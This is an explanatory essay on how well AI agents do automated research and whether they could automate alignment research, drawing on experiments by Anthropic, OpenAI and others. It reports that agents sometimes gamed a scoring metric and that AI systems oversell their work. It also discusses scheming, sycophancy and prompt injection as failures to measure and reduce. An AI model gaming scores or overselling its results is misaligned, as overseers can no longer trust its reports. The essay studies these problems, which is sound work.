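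The difference is in the tasks. In TasteVal, people have already chosen the problem and written a program that scores every attempt. If the model designs a bad experiment, the score soon shows this, and the model can try something else. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. When GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, it had no score to reveal the mistake and had to notice by itself that the result was implausible.

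The standards differ too. TasteVal compares models with people on one part of research, while Epoch AI asks whether a whole piece of work is good enough to use. Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a person still has to find and correct the remaining mistakes. A model can therefore choose the next experiment better than an expert and still write a report that the expert would send back.

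This strict standard also makes progress look slower than it is, because a model gets no credit for a task until it meets every requirement. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work.

### Who chooses the question

Neither test measures whether AI can choose a good research question, and Sakana AI's own researchers support the critics on this point. Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning that their ideas do not reach very far. They add that agents tend to make small changes that immediately raise the score, which can reduce research to little more than adjusting settings.

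The Agentic Scientist lets people take part in its research, as they did in its ALIFE paper on training neural networks without backpropagation. The system ran its other machine learning studies autonomously, including the one that produced the optimisation algorithm. But people still set the starting task for such studies, either by specifying it themselves or by writing a brief for an agent to work out in detail. The autonomous studies show that the system can pursue a goal well once it has one and can measure progress towards it.

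Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured how much human direction adds. Their agents had to create benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that test other AI agents. Creating a benchmark is a good test of ideas because a benchmark is of little use if every model already passes it, and of no use if the tasks are impossible. Each agent could revise its benchmark ten times, using the scores of the models that attempted it and criticism from AI judges.

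Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Opus 5 took no part in the revisions. The researchers then asked for a benchmark about whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' objections. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version the agent made from a one-sentence brief and 66 on the version it made from a detailed brief and a selection of sources. The scores of the models that the agent used for feedback fell further, to about half of what they had been without human help. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed brief lowered Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84.

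Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, especially in choosing ideas. The evidence that human help improves the results is convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only one run had no human help, and in that run the agent also chose a different subject. The detailed briefs also included useful sources as well as ideas. The team expects the pattern to change as models improve.

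The best counterexample comes from Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University, who let the agents choose their own questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports that all five consecutive runs produced a finished paper without human advice on the research. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. Fujimura reported every run, which avoids the objection that people picked out the best, as they did for Sakana AI's workshop paper. However, the reviewers saw only the papers, so their verdict has the weakness that Luo and colleagues identified.

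Getting there took 13 development runs, in which a sentence or two about the research area seemed to make a great difference to what the agent did. When the instructions named no area, the agent listed two ideas, chose a classical probability problem and finished in 12 minutes, although it had three hours. When the area was computer science, 7 of 15 ideas in one run were about topics such as compression and storage, apparently because the instructions limited how much storage the agent could use. After Fujimura suggested problems in society that open data could help with, 14 of 15 ideas were about such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of pollutants in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so the description of the area may not account for all of the difference.

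In the final system, the agent follows about 7,300 words of instructions and a separate 2,400-word procedure for finding a question. These tell it, for example, to discard any question whose answer follows from definitions, as a supervisor might teach a student to do. People still supplied much of the judgement, but they wrote it down once, and the same instructions can be used for any number of papers.

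## What the results imply for when AI could do alignment research

Before The AI Scientist existed, alignment researchers already planned to hand their work to AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said OpenAI then planned to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and ask it to work out how to align far more capable systems. A key part of the plan was to align the automated researcher first.

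AI agents now do well at research when a program scores every attempt, and much worse when they must judge for themselves whether a result makes sense. How soon they can do alignment research therefore depends on how much of it a program can score.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. An example is writing the code for an experiment that counts how often a model lies under pressure. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what that experiment implies about a more capable model, have no clear test, and experts may disagree about the result.

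### Anthropic's April experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic tried its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and test alignment methods on their own, on a problem it had deliberately made well defined. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI that knows more than its supervisors. If the strong model just copies its teacher, it copies the teacher's mistakes too. A good training method gets the strong model to use what it already knows and outperform the teacher.

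Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's answers. The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct answers instead. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student at 79.4% has recovered 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97.

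Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, checked whether each example's weak label agreed with the labels of examples that the strong model represents in a similar way. It combined this check with three other signals and trained the strong model only on the best-scoring half of the examples.

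The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents searched for new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test. They sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

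The agents' best method still worked on new tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

People also assigned the research directions, giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as weighting some training examples more than others. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents given more detailed direction, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that planned their own work.

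A method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiment was much less successful on a large model. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one method and suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. But they also observed that the agents tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

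A more basic limit is that calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, which the researchers had and hid from the agents. The experiment imitates a situation where an AI system knows more than the people supervising it, and those people may have no correct answers to check against. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat.

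### Ten known failures

The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was closer to the everyday work of making a model safer. It covered ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading.

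For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. The agents read a shared survey of earlier research. Before each experiment, they wrote a short paper describing the method, so that they could not change their account of it after seeing the result. They then trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

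Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they gained nothing by improving only on the easy benchmarks. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 27%, but the geometric mean is zero.

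On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every failure in audits where another AI system invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not carry over well, so the success depends on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

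The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In one pair of runs on sycophancy, agents closed 29% of the gap with the literature survey and 21% without it.

The training probably also made the models worse at following instructions. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed the check on general ability. But if the training had no real effect and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Several cases share a starting model, which makes the coincidence more likely, but some real loss is still the better explanation.

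Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. However, this compares the best of roughly 150 agent methods with the best of about four human ideas, and the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour, not as a direct contest. In that division, people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

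They then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the April experiment and with Li and colleagues' finding that human direction helps agents build better benchmarks. One likely reason is that all the August agents had read the published research, which may have already given them the expert advice they needed. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same general approach, which builds on a 2023 paper.

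The test most relevant to the future had an agent train a model slightly stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly towards a high score on that audit, while Anthropic's training has to deal with far more than ten failures.

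This is much better evidence of usefulness than the single failed transfer in April. It suggests that agents can already do a good part of the work on failures that people have identified and learned to measure.

### Errors that nobody notices

Both experiments relied on tests that people had built. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, worry that where no good test exists, research may look convincing but be wrong. Their argument does not require any AI system to be deceptive, and they set aside both deliberate sabotage and research that everyone knows has failed.

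They start from what alignment research must eventually produce, a reliable estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can safely measure this directly, because that would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about the next system's likelihood of scheming. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmarks are substitutes, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

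The next premise is that the evidence is correlated. Suppose ten studies each produce a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Someone who starts with even odds and treats the studies as independent will halve the odds of scheming ten times, which leaves a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, and together provide no more evidence than a single study would, the probability is 33%. Every study may be sound by its own standards, and someone who treats them as independent will still be far too confident. Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to know where. AI agents make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

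Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to overlook more errors in AI research than in human research. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. There will be far more research to check, and eventually some of it may use arguments that people can't follow.

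The evidence for this premise is incomplete. Automated papers often contain errors that are visible only in the code, and according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems oversell their work mostly on harder and larger tasks. But people did find these errors. The errors show that agents make serious mistakes and present flawed work well, but not that the mistakes will escape a careful check or that human researchers would make fewer.

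The last premise is that alignment may not allow a second attempt. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light, and the error harmed nobody before later experiments corrected it. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable system is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after releasing the system. This matters less for today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, and much more as systems become able to do lasting damage.

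Wen, Leike and their colleagues are more hopeful. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without overfitting. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. If that continues, people can leave well-specified problems to agents and work on the vague ones themselves.

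The two groups agree more than they seem to. Designing a test for scheming is a fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at supervising. If this task becomes the bottleneck, alignment research may speed up only until it reaches the part that is hardest to automate.

Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods might be used to train agents to evaluate fuzzy work, starting from people's imperfect judgement. Bowkis and colleagues reply that if nobody can evaluate a task, nobody can confirm that such training has worked on it. The April experiment contains a small example of this problem. The method that did well on mathematics made results worse when the researchers tried it on coding, and they could detect the failure only because they had the answers.

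The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Much alignment research is empirical and looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so he is optimistic about that part. He thinks other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. The Anthropic results fit this division well, since all of their successes are in empirical research.

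### Why March 2028 is not a date for alignment research

OpenAI has set public dates for automating AI research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

OpenAI met the first date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Meeting the first date makes the second more credible, but an automated researcher must also handle tasks that are not well defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) identifies leading agents' poor performance on such tasks as an unsolved bottleneck.

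OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The estimated success rate also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for watching training runs for problems.

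Both rates rose quickly over seven months, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The rates also don't measure the chance of completing a whole project. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, and nobody repaired the failures, it would succeed only 2% of the time. The real figure should be higher because agents can retry when they notice a failure, but they often fail to notice.

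OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The two jobs share skills such as writing code and running experiments. But research on making models more capable usually has a benchmark score to improve. Researchers train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat, and agents can improve quickly with that kind of feedback. If most AI research is like this, agents would reach the March 2028 target sooner, but reaching it would tell us little about their ability to judge whether a model is safe.

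The experiments may also take longer. In the August study, an agent could fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours. Some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and a single two-day trial would take up all 48 hours. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving in such cases, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

OpenAI uses agents in its own research, but people still do much of the fuzzy work. They set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

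When AI could do alignment research also depends on what companies choose to work on. The amount of safety and alignment work by OpenAI's researchers rose by 77% between January and September 2026, which the company links to new hires, staff who moved from other work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown could delay automated AI research and give alignment researchers more time.

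Agents are already finding useful ways to reduce known failures, so some alignment research will not have to wait until 2028. There is no comparable evidence for when they could decide which unknown failures to look for, or whether the evidence is strong enough to release a more capable system. OpenAI itself writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace. If automated AI research arrives on schedule but agents cannot make these judgements until later, people will have to assess stronger systems, arriving faster, with much the same judgement they have now.
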